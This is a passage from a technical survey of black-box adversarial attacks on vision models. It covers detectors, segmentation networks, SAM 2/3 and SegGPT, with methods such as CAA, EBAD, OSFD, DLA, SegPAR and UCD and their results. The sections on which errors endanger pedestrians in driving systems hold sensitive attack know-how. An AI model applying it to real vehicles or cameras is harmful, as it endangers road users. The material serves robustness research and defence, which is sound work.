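An operator can easily remove confidence scores from the output, so the attacker learns less from each answer. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) notes that scores give an attacker a large amount of information per query, which makes a wide range of optimization methods possible. NES depends on that information. Without scores, if the pedestrian's box is the same in both queries of a pair, the difference is zero and the attacker learns nothing about that direction. Random search has the same problem,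 because most squares produce no visible change and the attacker has no basis for keeping or discarding them.

A label-only attacker can measure progress by finding the lowest strength at which a pattern works, but each measurement takes about 20 queries, compared with one for an attacker who can see scores. ADBA reduces this number by comparing patterns in pairs, but still needs more than one query per comparison. The attacker also has to find a starting pattern that defeats the detector at some strength, and tries many images along the way that are much more visibly altered than the final one.

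It is hard to say how much this adds to the total effort of attacking a detector. Navaratnarajah and colleagues ran BlackCAtt on YOLOv11 with and without scores, but under different limits on the size of the change, so the success rates can't be compared. DPAttack does show that hiding scores is a weak defence by itself. Liu and colleagues also tested DPAttack on four commercial image-labelling services, using only the labels they returned. With ε at 0.05, the version that picks its own block size succeeded on every test image sent to Google's and Imagga's services, on 90% at Baidu's and on 75% at Tencent's. The median number of queries was 21 to 23.

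Those services return labels for a whole image. A detector that returns no scores still reports box positions, so an attacker can use the IoU term in PRFA's loss to measure a shift of a few pixels and decide which direction to continue in.

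## Can attacks built on other models replace most of the queries?

An attacker who can't query the target freely can build the perturbation on a surrogate model instead, replacing the thousands of queries that PRFA needs with computation on their own machine. If the perturbation transfers to the target, the attack needs no queries. Some methods still send a few, to check whether an attempt worked or to decide what to try next.

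### Why perturbations transfer, and why they often don't

Training rewards a detector for using any pattern that helps predict the labels, including faint textures that people don't notice and that small changes can erase or imitate. Researchers call these non-robust features. *AugTrans* (Pandey, Mi and colleagues, 2026) uses them to explain why attacks transfer between models. Networks trained on similar images learn many of the same non-robust features, so noise that disrupts these features in one network tends to disrupt them in another. The paper also cites evidence that convolutional networks and transformers develop similar internal representations when they learn the same task.

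However, a perturbation can exploit quirks of the surrogate, much as a model can overfit its training data. Winter and colleagues give an extreme example with TOG, a white-box attack from 2020. TOG lowered mAP from 78.7 to 1.9 on its own copy of YOLOv3, but only from 75.8 to 59.5 on another implementation of YOLOv3.

The choice of surrogate can decide whether an attack works. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tests attacks between all 3,540 ordered pairs of 60 networks that recognize faked images. Attacks transferred better between networks with the same backbone or the same training data, and which of these mattered more depended on the attack. The size of the effect may differ for object detectors, which perform a different task. The paper also warns that a low success rate from one surrogate, or an average over many, can hide another surrogate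 that would have worked.

### CAA: changing the rest of the scene to match

Detectors use the whole scene to recognize an object. *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (Cai, Xie and colleagues, 2021) exploits this with a method now known as CAA. To give one object a false label, CAA also changes other objects so that the scene fits the label.

The attacker first builds a context graph from a labelled dataset. For each pair of classes, it records how often they appear together, how far apart they usually are and how large they are. Suppose a photograph shows two birds, and the attacker wants the detector to report the lower one as a table. The attack then proceeds as follows:

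1. Build a perturbation that makes Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, the two surrogates, label the lower bird "table".
2. Send the image to the target, and stop if it reports a table there.
3. Otherwise, add a helper object. The attacker draws its class at random from the classes that accompany tables, in proportion to how often they do. "Chair" has a probability of 0.46, so the upper bird might become a chair.
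4. Build a new perturbation for both changes and query again. Continue with up to five helpers. When the image has no more objects to relabel, invent new ones at a typical distance and size.

This takes two to six queries. The answers only tell the attacker when to stop, so the target doesn't need to return scores.

Cai and colleagues tested CAA on images with two to six objects. They counted an attack as successful if the target predicted the chosen class in a box that had an IoU above 0.3 with the original object. At ε = 10, CAA succeeded in an average of 29.2% of attempts across six unseen detectors on PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark with 20 classes, and 17.6% on COCO. Attacks that changed only the chosen object succeeded in 17.6% of attempts on PASCAL VOC and 10.5% on COCO.

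Context explains only part of that gain. Helpers with random classes and positions reached 26.7% on VOC and 13.9% on COCO, achieving about four-fifths of the improvement on VOC and half on COCO. This is probably partly because every helper gives the attacker another attempt. The first attempt has no helpers, so later ones can only add successes.

The attacker doesn't need the target's training data to build the graph. Cai and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.90 between the co-occurrence patterns in VOC and COCO. *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (2022) plans the whole attack from a co-occurrence matrix, without querying the target. The target in that work also checks whether the reported objects plausibly belong together, so making consistent changes helps the attacker pass this check.

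### EBAD: using queries to adjust the surrogates

CAA attacks its two surrogates by adding their losses with fixed weights. *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2023) found that the choice of weights matters a great deal. In its targeted attacks, YOLOv3's loss was nearly 60 times as large as Faster R-CNN's, so an attack using the unweighted sum was optimized mostly against YOLOv3. At ε = 10, that attack succeeded in 91.5% of attempts on YOLOv3, 27.9% on Faster R-CNN, and no more than 13.4% on any unseen detector.

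Their method, EBAD, first balances the surrogates. With N surrogates, it multiplies the loss Lᵢ of surrogate i by

αᵢ = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_N) / (N × Lᵢ)

If the two surrogates' losses are 60 and 1, the weights are 61 / 120 ≈ 0.51 and 61 / 2 = 30.5, which can be computed without any queries. Each weighted loss is then 30.5, so both surrogates count equally.

EBAD then queries the target to improve the weights:

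1. Build a perturbation with the balanced weights and send the image to the target.
2. If the attack fails, raise or lower the weight of one surrogate, build a new perturbation and query again.
3. Keep the weight that brings the target closest to the desired output, and move on to the next surrogate.

EBAD needs so few queries because it searches over only one weight per surrogate, whereas PRFA searches over hundreds of thousands of pixel values. However, EBAD needs more information from each query. Winter and colleagues classify it as grey-box because it uses the target's loss, which a detector doesn't normally return. A real attacker would have to approximate the loss from the boxes and scores.

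The table shows the percentage of targeted attacks that succeeded on VOC images at ε = 10, with Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as surrogates.

| Attack | Queries | RetinaNet | Libra R-CNN | FoveaBox | FreeAnchor | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted ensemble | 0 | 11.6 | 9.2 | 9.0 | 13.4 | 5.6 |
| EBAD, balancing only | 0 | 30.9 | 33.4 | 27.2 | 36.0 | 12.2 |
| EBAD, balancing and queries | up to 5 | 53.2 | 56.6 | 47.2 | 57.4 | 29.0 |
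| CAA | up to 6 | 22.6 | 20.4 | 33.6 | 39.2 | 20.2 |

Five queries added 17 to 23 percentage points, and most of the gain came from the first two. The comparison may favour CAA, because Winter and colleagues report that CAA's ε limits the change at each step of the attack rather than the total change.

More surrogates also helped. When Cai, Tan and Asif went from two surrogates to five, success rose from 53.2% to 68.9% on RetinaNet and from 29.0% to 53.2% on DETR, although all five surrogates were convolutional. These figures aren't directly comparable with PRFA's, because EBAD is meant to relabel one object, while PRFA is meant to ruin every box in the image.

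EBAD also works on semantic segmentation. The next table gives results on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, at ε = 8. The untargeted attack used six surrogates and the targeted one used five. The targeted attack is meant to make the model assign one particular wrong class to the largest region in the image, often the road or a building.

| Measure | PSPNet, ResNet-50 | PSPNet, ResNet-101 | DeepLabV3, ResNet-50 | DeepLabV3, ResNet-101 |
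|---|---|---|---|---|
| mIoU without attack | 77.9 | 78.3 | 79.1 | 77.1 |
| mIoU, untargeted, no queries | 3.6 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| mIoU, untargeted, 20 queries | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Region relabelled, targeted, no queries | 52.2% | 23.9% | 51.8% | 16.1% |
| Region relabelled, targeted, 20 queries | 92.9% | 69.1% | 89.0% | 69.7% |

Transfer alone almost completely destroyed the label maps, so queries could add little there, but queries made a large difference when the attacker wanted a particular wrong class. All the surrogates had ResNet-50 backbones, which probably explains why targets with the same backbone were easier to control without queries.

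A perturbation made only for detectors had little effect on a segmentation model, and vice versa. When Cai, Tan and Asif used surrogates of both kinds, a single perturbation per image reached success rates of 60% to 70% on both RetinaNet and PSPNet at ε = 10.

### OSFD: distorting the features

Detectors differ widely in how they turn features into boxes, but many have similar backbones. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore attacks the backbone's features directly. Its method, OSFD, runs the image through the surrogate's backbone and finds the features that matter most for the objects. It then changes the pixels to weaken those features and strengthen the ones around the objects' boundaries, so that other detectors are more likely to confuse object and background. OSFD also applies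 random transformations to the image while building the perturbation, to make it less dependent on the surrogate.

OSFD sends no queries to the target, but the attacker can't choose which errors the target makes. It may miss objects, detect false objects and assign wrong labels in the same image.

### How well the three methods transfer

In February 2026, Winter and colleagues published a comparison of these attacks on detectors trained on COCO, using the VOC2007 test images. For EBAD, they sent the queries to one of the surrogates and then tested the finished images on other detectors. The EBAD results therefore show transfer without any queries to the target, and understate how well the attack works when it can query the target.

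The table gives the percentage by which each attack reduced mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, with the surrogate in brackets. CAA and EBAD ran with ε = 30, while OSFD's largest pixel change was 7.

| Target (backbone) | Clean mAP | CAA | EBAD (YOLOv3) | OSFD (YOLOv3) | OSFD (Faster R-CNN) | OSFD (Mask R-CNN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS (ResNet-50) | 78.9 | 41.2 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 |
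| DETR (ResNet-50) | 80.3 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 |
| Mask R-CNN (Swin-T) | 86.9 | 15.8 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 77.6 | white-box |
| YOLOX (CSPNet) | 87.5 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 |
| DINO (Swin-L) | 89.6 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 |

OSFD was by far the most effective attack. With YOLOv3 as the surrogate, it reduced YOLOX's mAP to about 14 but left DINO's at 65. With a Mask R-CNN surrogate that had a transformer backbone (Swin), it reduced DINO's mAP to about 54. CAA and EBAD hardly affected either detector.

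On a TITAN RTX graphics card, EBAD took 17 seconds per image, OSFD took 44 and CAA took 84. PRFA's queries take a similar time if the target processes 30 images per second, so transfer mainly reduces contact with the target. None of the three is fast enough to attack live video frame by frame. A camera running at 30 frames per second records 1,320 frames while OSFD processes one.

### Do transformer detectors resist transfer?

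Winter and colleagues' results support their conclusion that modern attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based detectors only for DINO, not for transformers in general. OSFD attacks built on each of the three surrogates cut the mAP of DETR, the original transformer detector, by about 90%. The attack built on YOLOv3 cut the mAP of Mask R-CNN with a transformer backbone by 85.5%.

DINO is newer and more accurate than DETR, and the tested version has a Swin-L backbone instead of ResNet-50. *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) lists about 217 million parameters for DINO with Swin-L and 40 million for DETR. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the transformer design from those of size, training and backbone. The backbone probably matters, since the surrogate with a Swin backbone did the most damage to DINO. Being newer may also help DINO resist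 attacks, since YOLOX resisted CAA and EBAD even though it is convolutional.

Pandey and colleagues ran a more informative test by giving DINO a ResNet-50 backbone. Their attack, AugTrans, uses only Faster R-CNN as a surrogate. At each of 160 steps, it makes ten altered copies of the image and averages their gradients, so the perturbation has to work under many conditions. It rotates some copies around an object's centre, resizes others more strongly if the objects are large, and also adds noise.

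With ε = 5, AugTrans lowered DETR's mAP (the main COCO score) from 42.5 to 2.8. DINO scored 5.4 under the same attack, compared with the clean score of 49.2 that Jayasundara and colleagues give for DINO with this backbone. Pandey and colleagues ran each experiment only once and didn't test the larger Swin-L version. Even so, a transformer detector can clearly fail under noise that an attacker developed entirely on a convolutional one.

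The Swin-L version has held up better in other tests too. Jayasundara and colleagues list five older surrogate attacks that lowered its mAP from 56.8 to between 42.3 and 50.7, despite a budget of 16 levels. The same attacks reduced DETR to between 12.7 and 28.6 mAP.

Transfer between families also depends on the direction. *AdvSerial* (2026), a study of adversarial patches against pedestrian detectors, reports that patches developed on Deformable DETR succeeded against YOLO models about 74% of the time, while patches developed on YOLO models succeeded against Deformable DETR 16% to 62% of the time. YOLO patches did even worse on Faster R-CNN, at 4% to 30%. Both models are convolutional, so the division between convolutional and transformer detectors doesn't explain that result.

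### Attacks designed for transformers

Transformer detectors are vulnerable to white-box attacks. *NumbOD* (Zhou, Li et al., 2025) reduced Deformable DETR's mAP on COCO from 60.8 to 1.7 at an IoU threshold of 0.5. An attacker without access to the model needs a surrogate with similar weaknesses, and several recent methods use transformers as surrogates.

*Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (2025) introduced AFOG, an attack that learns where in the image to concentrate its changes. AFOG worked on twelve transformer detectors, but Winter and colleagues left it out of their main comparison because its effect was fragile. In their test, it reduced DETR's mAP to 13.2 at the image size used for the attack, but the mAP was 66.6 when they resized the attacked images to their original dimensions.

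The newer attack by Jayasundara and colleagues targets attention. In DETR's encoder, each location in the feature grid combines information from all the others, and attention weights determine how much each one contributes. The attack selects the locations inside detected boxes and changes the pixels until the weights there are nearly uniform. Each of these locations then receives much the same mixture of the whole scene, and the detector loses the information it needs to tell objects apart. DINO's encoder uses only a few points for each location, so the attack changes the weights of those points.

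With full access and ε = 8, this reduced DETR from 42.1 to 0.97 mAP and DINO with Swin-L from 56.8 to 1.44. Jayasundara and colleagues tested transfer only between DETR and the ResNet-50 version of DINO. Perturbations made on DETR reduced DINO to 12.2 mAP, and those made on DINO reduced DETR to 12.4. AugTrans reduced this version of DINO's mAP further with a smaller perturbation budget and a convolutional surrogate, but it used far more computation. A surrogate from the target's own family is therefore not always the best choice, and the attack method can matter more.

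Pandey and colleagues also compare AugTrans with BFDA, an earlier attack that disrupts attention. BFDA reduced DETR to 1.2 mAP and DINO to 1.8, compared with 5.8 and 6.8 for AugTrans, but BFDA requires the attacker to know the target's architecture.

### What the benchmark leaves out

Winter and colleagues write that no attack in their benchmark could compromise modern detectors in a realistic black-box scenario. This finding covers transfer attacks, since they included no purely query-based attack and gave EBAD no access to the final target. An attacker who can query the target may do better. EBAD's success rate on DETR rose from 12.2% to 29.0% with five queries, and GARSDC, which starts on surrogate models and then queries the target, reduced DETR to 6.0 mAP. We can't infer from either result how these attacks would affect DINO with Swin-L.

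All the detectors in the benchmark also trained on COCO. A manufacturer may train its detector on private images from its own cameras, and attacks might then transfer less well, because shared training data helped transfer in the deepfake study. Pandey and colleagues tested transfer between datasets and report that perturbations developed on VOC reduced a COCO-trained YOLOv5s from 75% to almost zero mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. But elsewhere in the paper they give the same model a clean score of 48.1% on COCO, so it is unclear what the experiment measured.

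## How do black-box attacks damage segmentation?

An attacker has to change the labels of whole regions to attack a semantic segmentation model, instead of removing a few boxes. A Cityscapes street image has 2,048 × 1,024 pixels, so the model assigns about 2.1 million labels. The attacker has to change many of them, but each query returns them all, so the attacker can see exactly which ones have changed.

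### Counting wrong pixels

Chen, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into Decision-based Black-box Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, write the attacker's goal as a count:

maximise Σᵢ 1[f(x + δ)ᵢ ≠ yᵢ] over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here f(x + δ)ᵢ is the label the model gives to pixel i of the attacked image, yᵢ is the correct label, and 1[…] equals 1 when the two differ and 0 when they agree. A real attacker rarely has the correct labels. *SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own labels for the clean image instead.

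The sum gives every pixel the same weight, while mIoU gives every class the same weight. Take a mask of 4 × 4 pixels in which a person (P) stands on a road (R), and two attacks that each flip two pixels:

```
Clean        Attack A     Attack B
R R R R      R R R R      P P R R
R P P R      R P P R      R P P R
R P P R      R R R R      R P P R
R R R R      R R R R      R R R R
```

Attack A makes the model label the lower half of the person as road. The IoU is 2/4 = 0.50 for the person and 12/14 ≈ 0.86 for the road, so mIoU falls from 1 to 0.68. Attack B makes the model label a patch of road as a person. The IoU is then 4/6 ≈ 0.67 for the person and 10/12 ≈ 0.83 for the road, so mIoU falls to 0.75. The pixel count is 2 for both attacks.

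An attack guided by that count therefore gains little from targeting small objects. Song and colleagues found that a search over the whole image soon uses most of its queries on a few regions that are large or whose labels are easy to change. Chen and colleagues found that a simple random attack did more damage when it was set to lower the image's mIoU than when it was set to lower the share of correct pixels.

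Either measure gives an attacker who sees only labels something close to a score. A small change to the image may change the labels of a few pixels along the edge of an object, and the attacker can count them. This is why Chen and colleagues could run score-based attacks such as NES and Square Attack on segmentation models that returned only labels, and why hiding confidence scores protects a segmentation model even less than it protects a detector.

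In classification, the Boundary Attack and similar attacks start from a heavily altered image and shrink the change while the label stays wrong. This is harder in segmentation because every reduction returns some pixels to their correct labels, so there is no single boundary to follow. Another difficulty is that a change that makes one region wrong can restore the correct labels in a region that an earlier change had flipped.

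### Discrete Linear Attack: stripes

Chen and colleagues believed theirs to be the first study of label-only attacks on semantic segmentation. They noticed that noise patches interfered with each other less when they didn't overlap, and that thin lines did more damage than patches while being harder to see. Their Discrete Linear Attack (DLA) has two phases:

1. Shift every row of the image by +ε or −ε at random and query the model, then do the same with the columns. Alternate between the two for the first fifth of the queries, and keep the pattern that gives the lowest mIoU.
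2. Reverse the signs of the whole pattern, then of each half, each quarter and so on. Keep a reversal if it lowers mIoU further.

A row pattern for a Cityscapes image has 1,024 signs, whereas choosing a sign separately for every pixel and colour channel would require about 6.3 million.

The table shows mIoU after 50 queries per image, with ε = 8. It covers 150 randomly sampled images from Cityscapes and 250 from ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes with 150 classes.

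| Model | Cityscapes, clean | Square Attack | DLA | ADE20K, clean | Square Attack | DLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 77.9 | 35.5 | 3.2 | 33.5 | 23.9 | 8.2 |
| PSPNet | 77.8 | 48.5 | 2.1 | 37.7 | 26.9 | 10.2 |
| DeepLabV3 | 77.7 | 54.5 | 1.8 | 39.4 | 27.7 | 11.3 |
| SegFormer | 80.4 | 56.7 | 18.1 | 43.7 | 35.4 | 28.9 |
| MaskFormer | 73.9 | 50.9 | 2.8 | 45.5 | 26.3 | 12.1 |

Most of this damage comes from the stripes. With only ten queries, DLA lowered SegFormer to 18.9 on Cityscapes, and a run that short tries just two striped patterns before it starts reversing signs. When Chen and colleagues replaced the second phase with random changes, the attack was less than one point weaker at 200 queries. DLA therefore hardly searches at all and relies on a type of noise that these networks handle very badly, much as classifiers and SAM did with DPAttack's starting pattern.

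The gap to Square Attack is odd, because the original version of that attack also starts from one-pixel stripes of ±ε. The comparison may have left out this start, or Square Attack's coloured stripes may do less harm than DLA's. The strongest of the older attacks, a gradient estimator called Bandits, lowered PSPNet to 20.8 on Cityscapes in 50 queries.

SegFormer was the most robust model on both datasets. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its attention layers, which is plausible but unproven. MaskFormer also uses attention, in a transformer decoder on a convolutional backbone, but its performance collapsed like that of the convolutional models, so if attention helps, it seems to help in the backbone.

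### SegPAR: a few pixels in every class

SegPAR changes few pixels, setting each of their colour channels to 0 or 255. It too uses only the predicted labels. The attack first queries the model with the clean image and divides the image into one region per predicted class. A small neural network then chooses which pixels to change in each region and what colours to give them, and learns from the model's predictions which choices work. Because each class has its own region and reward, the attack targets a traffic light even if the road's labels would be easier to change.

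SegPAR's reward also penalizes pixels that revert to their original labels. An older attack, RFPAR, rewards every label that changes between one step and the next. If a step makes 30 new pixels wrong and returns 20 others to their original labels, RFPAR counts all 50 changes as progress, while SegPAR's reward is 30 − 20 = 10. SegPAR gives no reward when a pixel moves from one wrong class to another.

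Song and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 queries per image and aimed to change about 5% of the pixels. These are the results on 100 Cityscapes images:

| Model | Clean mIoU | RFPAR, labels only | SegPAR | Pixels SegPAR changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet | 79.3 | 15.3 | 5.7 | 3.5% |
| DeepLabV3 | 79.8 | 17.6 | 10.1 | 3.3% |
| SegFormer | 80.2 | 56.6 | 34.1 | 4.0% |
| SETR | 78.0 | 52.7 | 48.1 | 3.9% |

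SegFormer and SETR, which have transformer backbones, again lost less. On the 20-class VOC benchmark, DeepLabV3 fell from 86.1 to 23.8 with an average of 680 queries. DLA needs far fewer queries than SegPAR, but the two attacks limit their changes to the image in different ways. DLA adds faint stripes across the whole image, while SegPAR leaves over 95% of a street scene untouched and scatters black, white and brightly coloured dots over the rest.

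### What about real-time networks?

Few results exist for the fast segmentation networks that a vehicle might run, or for YOLO's segmentation variants. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) reports that attacks changed more of the predictions of PIDNet, a real-time network, than of the larger DeepLabv3+, and often more than of SETR or SegFormer. These weren't query attacks, so the results are only indirect evidence that faster networks are less robust to query attacks. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) covers patches that transfer between real-time networks.

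YOLO's segmentation models build each mask from a detection, so the detector results are probably the best available guide to them.

### FSPGD: making the features disagree

An attacker who can't query the target can use a surrogate, as with detectors. EBAD's ensemble of surrogates brought PSPNet and DeepLabV3 below 5 mIoU without queries. Giving up queries may even make an attack only slightly less effective. *A Generative Victim Model for Segmentation* (2024) reports that, against models that find camouflaged objects, its query-free attack did about as well as attacks that used 1,000 queries.

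*FSPGD* (Park, Park and Shin, 2025) examines why ordinary attacks transfer poorly between segmentation models. It finds that a network gives nearly the same internal features to all objects of one class, such as three cars in a street. The paper argues that an attack on the output therefore disturbs each car in much the same way, and that a perturbation with so little variety is less likely to work on another model.

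FSPGD needs white-box access to the surrogate and none to the target. It takes the feature vectors from a middle layer and measures how similar they are by their cosine. With a(i) for the attacked image's vector at location i and c(i) for the clean one, the attack maximises

L = λ × L_ex + (1 − λ) × L_in

L_ex = −(average of cos(c(i), a(i)) over all locations i)

L_in = −½ × (average of cos(a(p), a(q)) over pairs p, q that were similar in the clean image)

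The external term, L_ex, pushes each location away from its own clean features. The internal term, L_in, pushes the three cars' features away from each other, counting a pair as similar if the cosine similarity of its clean features is above 0.5. The weight λ rises steadily from 0 towards 1 over 20 steps, so the attack first makes the cars differ and then moves all of them away from their clean features. This order matters because the internal term was weak alone, and mixing the two in fixed equal parts was no better than using the external term alone.

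The next table shows mIoU on Cityscapes at ε = 8/255. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard white-box attack, repeatedly takes a small step along the sign of the gradient.

| Surrogate | Attack | PSPNet, ResNet-101 | DeepLabV3, ResNet-101 | SegFormer | Mask2Former |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 65.7 | 67.2 | 60.6 | 68.2 |
| PSPNet, ResNet-50 | PGD | 18.8 | 19.4 | 48.9 | 59.7 |
| PSPNet, ResNet-50 | FSPGD | 5.1 | 3.3 | 41.3 | 47.3 |
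| SegFormer | PGD | 32.0 | 38.3 | white-box | 48.4 |
| SegFormer | FSPGD | 21.2 | 22.1 | white-box | 39.9 |

When FSPGD transfers from one convolutional network to another, almost none of the label map survives, but the two transformer models keep more than half of their original mIoU. Using a transformer as the surrogate doesn't solve this, since the lowest score on Mask2Former, 36.9, came from a convolutional surrogate, PSPNet with a ResNet-101 backbone. Park and colleagues also used the layers that had transferred best on average in their own tests. An attacker would have to choose a layer by testing on other models, and might pick a worse one.

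### Which errors matter on the road

A driving system uses the label map to decide where the car can go, but mIoU is a poor measure of how well the map serves that purpose. A pedestrian who covers 60 × 150 = 9,000 pixels of a Cityscapes image accounts for only 0.4% of its labels. If an attack erased every pedestrian from the label maps across the dataset and changed nothing else, the IoU for "person" might fall from 80% to zero, but the mean over 19 classes would drop by only 80 / 19 ≈ 4 points. A model that scored 78% before the attack would then score about 74%, which still looks like a good result.

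The harm also depends on which label the erased pixels receive. If a pedestrian is labelled as road, the planner treats the space as free, whereas a pedestrian labelled as a rider or a pole is still an obstacle to stop for. An attack can also create false drivable area by causing the model to label a pavement, verge or barrier as road. The opposite error, labelling road as an obstacle, may cause needless braking, which mainly endangers the traffic behind.

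DLA, SegPAR and FSPGD are designed only to make labels wrong, and an mIoU of 3 doesn't show which wrong labels replaced the correct ones. A score that low implies that the map is wrong nearly everywhere, which other sensors or a simple plausibility check have a fair chance of detecting. SegPAR comes closest to measuring the dangerous case, because Song and colleagues tracked the IoU of each DeepLabV3 class. They found that persons, riders, traffic signs and traffic lights lost most of their IoU within about 200 queries. EBAD's targeted attack shows that an attacker can also choose which wrong class the model predicts.

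### Universal perturbations for SAM 2 and SAM 3

Attacks on the Segment Anything models have to work without the attacker knowing which object the user will ask for. Most recent attacks use a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker computes once and adds to every image. Computing the pattern only once also avoids the delay that rules out OSFD for live video, provided the attacker can alter the camera's digital output. The computation usually requires full access to the model, which is easy to get because Meta has released the models openly.

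| Attack | Tested on | Access to the tested model | ε | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAP-SAM2 | SAM 2 (tiny), video, point prompts | White-box | 10/255 | above 76 mIoU on average | 34 to 42 mIoU |
| AdvPCS | Three SAM 3 models, images, text prompts | White-box | 10/255 | 78.4 mIoU | 4.0 mIoU |
| UCD | SAM 3, images, text prompts | White-box | 8/255 | 59.4 mask AP | 18.7 mask AP |
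| UCD | SAM 3.1, images, text prompts | None, built on SAM 3 | 8/255 | 45.8 mask AP | 13.7 mask AP |

Mask AP is average precision with the overlap measured on masks instead of boxes.

Attacks on the first SAM transferred poorly to SAM 2. *Vanish into Thin Air* (Zhou, Hu et al., 2025) found that DarkSAM, an earlier universal attack, cut SAM's mIoU by 98% but SAM 2's by only 22%. SAM 2 stores the prompt from the first frame and features from several earlier frames, so when the attack altered a single frame in the middle of a video, the memory largely repaired the mask. The paper's own attack, UAP-SAM2, alters every frame. It makes objects look like background, moves each frame's features away from the clean ones, and makes the features of successive frames as different as possible. The memory then fills with contradictory information, and the errors grow as the video goes on.

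*Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (Wang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports that attacking only SAM 3's shared score for whether a concept is in the image did little damage, even though that score can suppress every mask. When the concept part of the paper's UCD attack targeted this score alone, average mask AP was 57.3, barely below the clean 59.4. Targeting the candidates' own scores lowered it to 37.5, and targeting the product of the two lowered it to 18.7. The full attack also shrinks and displaces the masks and distorts the image features that all prompts share. Removing the feature distortion weakened the attack most.

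Wang and colleagues needed only 100 training images, with up to four phrases each, but the attack's success depended heavily on the perturbation budget. At ε = 4/255 the perturbation hardly worked, leaving a score of 56.7, while at 16/255 the score fell to 5.8.

The damage also depends on the type of prompt. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* presents AdvPCS, which trains on text, point and box prompts together and concentrates on the phrasing or box that is hardest to attack. On videos from the YouTube-VOS dataset, it cut SAM 3 from 85.3 to 6.3 mIoU with point prompts but only from 88.3 to 39.6 with boxes. A box marks where the object is, so the model has less to infer from the damaged image. On still images from the same dataset, also with box prompts, the attack cut SAM 3 from 88.2 to 4.2 mIoU, but it cut EfficientSAM3, a smaller model derived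 from the SAM family, only from 71.0 to 59.4.

*BREPS* (Moskalenko, Kuznetsov et al., 2026) used white-box access to search for bad box prompts without changing the images, and found that moving a box by one pixel can sharply change the mask's quality.

### From SAM 3 to SAM 3.1, and from images to video

UCD's result on SAM 3.1 is the clearest black-box evidence in this group. Wang and colleagues built the perturbation on SAM 3 and applied it unchanged to the newer version. SAM 3.1 lost 70% of its mask AP, about as much as SAM 3 (68%). The similar losses suggest that the two versions compute very similar features. The result should concern anyone who deploys a private variant of a public model, but it is little evidence of how well the attack transfers to an unrelated one.

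To test how long the damage lasts in video, Wang and colleagues added the image-trained perturbation to the first frames of 15-frame clips and scored only the clean frames that followed. After one attacked frame, mask AP on the other 14 was 4.0 points lower than without the attack. After 14 attacked frames, it was 10.4 points lower on the one remaining clean frame, down from 53.9 to 43.6. SAM 3's memory thus carries some of the error forward, but the model mostly recovers once the attack stops. The AdvPCS figures for video show how well SAM 3 segments the attacked frames themselves.

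### Visual in-context segmentation, by queries alone

Some models take an example instead of a prompt. The user supplies a picture with its coloured mask, and the model paints a mask in the same style for a new picture. SegGPT and Painter work this way and can be used to label training images automatically. In *Query-Only Prompt-Agnostic Attacks on Visual In-Context Learning*, Hu, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) attacked these models using only queries, without white-box access or a surrogate model. The attacker sees the painted output but doesn't know which example the operator will use later.

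Color Hijack, the first of their two attacks, makes the model paint objects in the background colour, so they vanish. Task Hijack makes it paint all the objects in one colour, so separate people merge. Both estimate gradients from paired queries, much as NES does, but they search for a coarse pattern of 64 × 64 pixels, which has only 12,288 values, and enlarge it to the full image. With 32 random directions per step, the estimate's cosine with the true gradient is roughly √(32 / 12,288) ≈ 0.05, several times higher than the 0.007 for a full-size image with 50 directions.

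The attacker needs an example to query the model with, and the choice strongly affects how much damage the attack does. Hu and colleagues had the model segment the clean image, then used that image and the predicted mask as the example. In a paired test on SegGPT at ε = 16/255, this choice let Color Hijack reduce the object pixels left in place to 15.5% when the model was prompted with examples not used in the attack. When the attack used a randomly chosen example from the same dataset instead, 91.8% remained.

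The objective mattered just as much. An attack that only pushed the output away from the original, with the same number of queries, left more than 98% of the object pixels intact. In-context models seem to tolerate undirected disturbance much better than PSPNet or DeepLabV3. Task Hijack had a more moderate effect. It reduced SegGPT's count of separate objects by a third and merged about 40% of the pairs of people into the same mask.

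Hu and colleagues also trained a YOLO segmentation model on labels from SegGPT. When Color Hijack corrupted 30% of those labels, the model's mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 fell from 76.1 to 28.1. The attack affected YOLO through its training data, so this result doesn't show how YOLO would respond to an altered input.

A full run of Color Hijack takes 39,000 queries per image (600 steps of 65 queries each), compared with 50 for DLA. After 13,000 queries, about half of the object pixels still remained in SegGPT's output.

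## Do black-box attacks work as printed patches and altered objects?

An attacker on a street can rarely edit the camera's image files but can alter an object in front of the camera. The alteration has to keep working as the camera moves and the light changes. The evidence that this works comes from edited image files, rendered 3D scenes, printed objects and a few drives past a real target, listed here from most evidence to least.

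### From a pixel budget to an area limit

An L∞ attack with ε = 8 changes pixels all over the image, including the sky, the road and every building. An attacker can't repaint all of these, and the pattern would fit only one camera position, because a pixel that shows a wall in one frame may show a car in the next. The changes are also at most eight brightness levels, about 3% of the range, and printing, sunlight and camera processing can easily shift colours by more than that.

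An adversarial patch changes few pixels, but by any amount. If the mask m is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and p holds the patch's colours, the attacked image is

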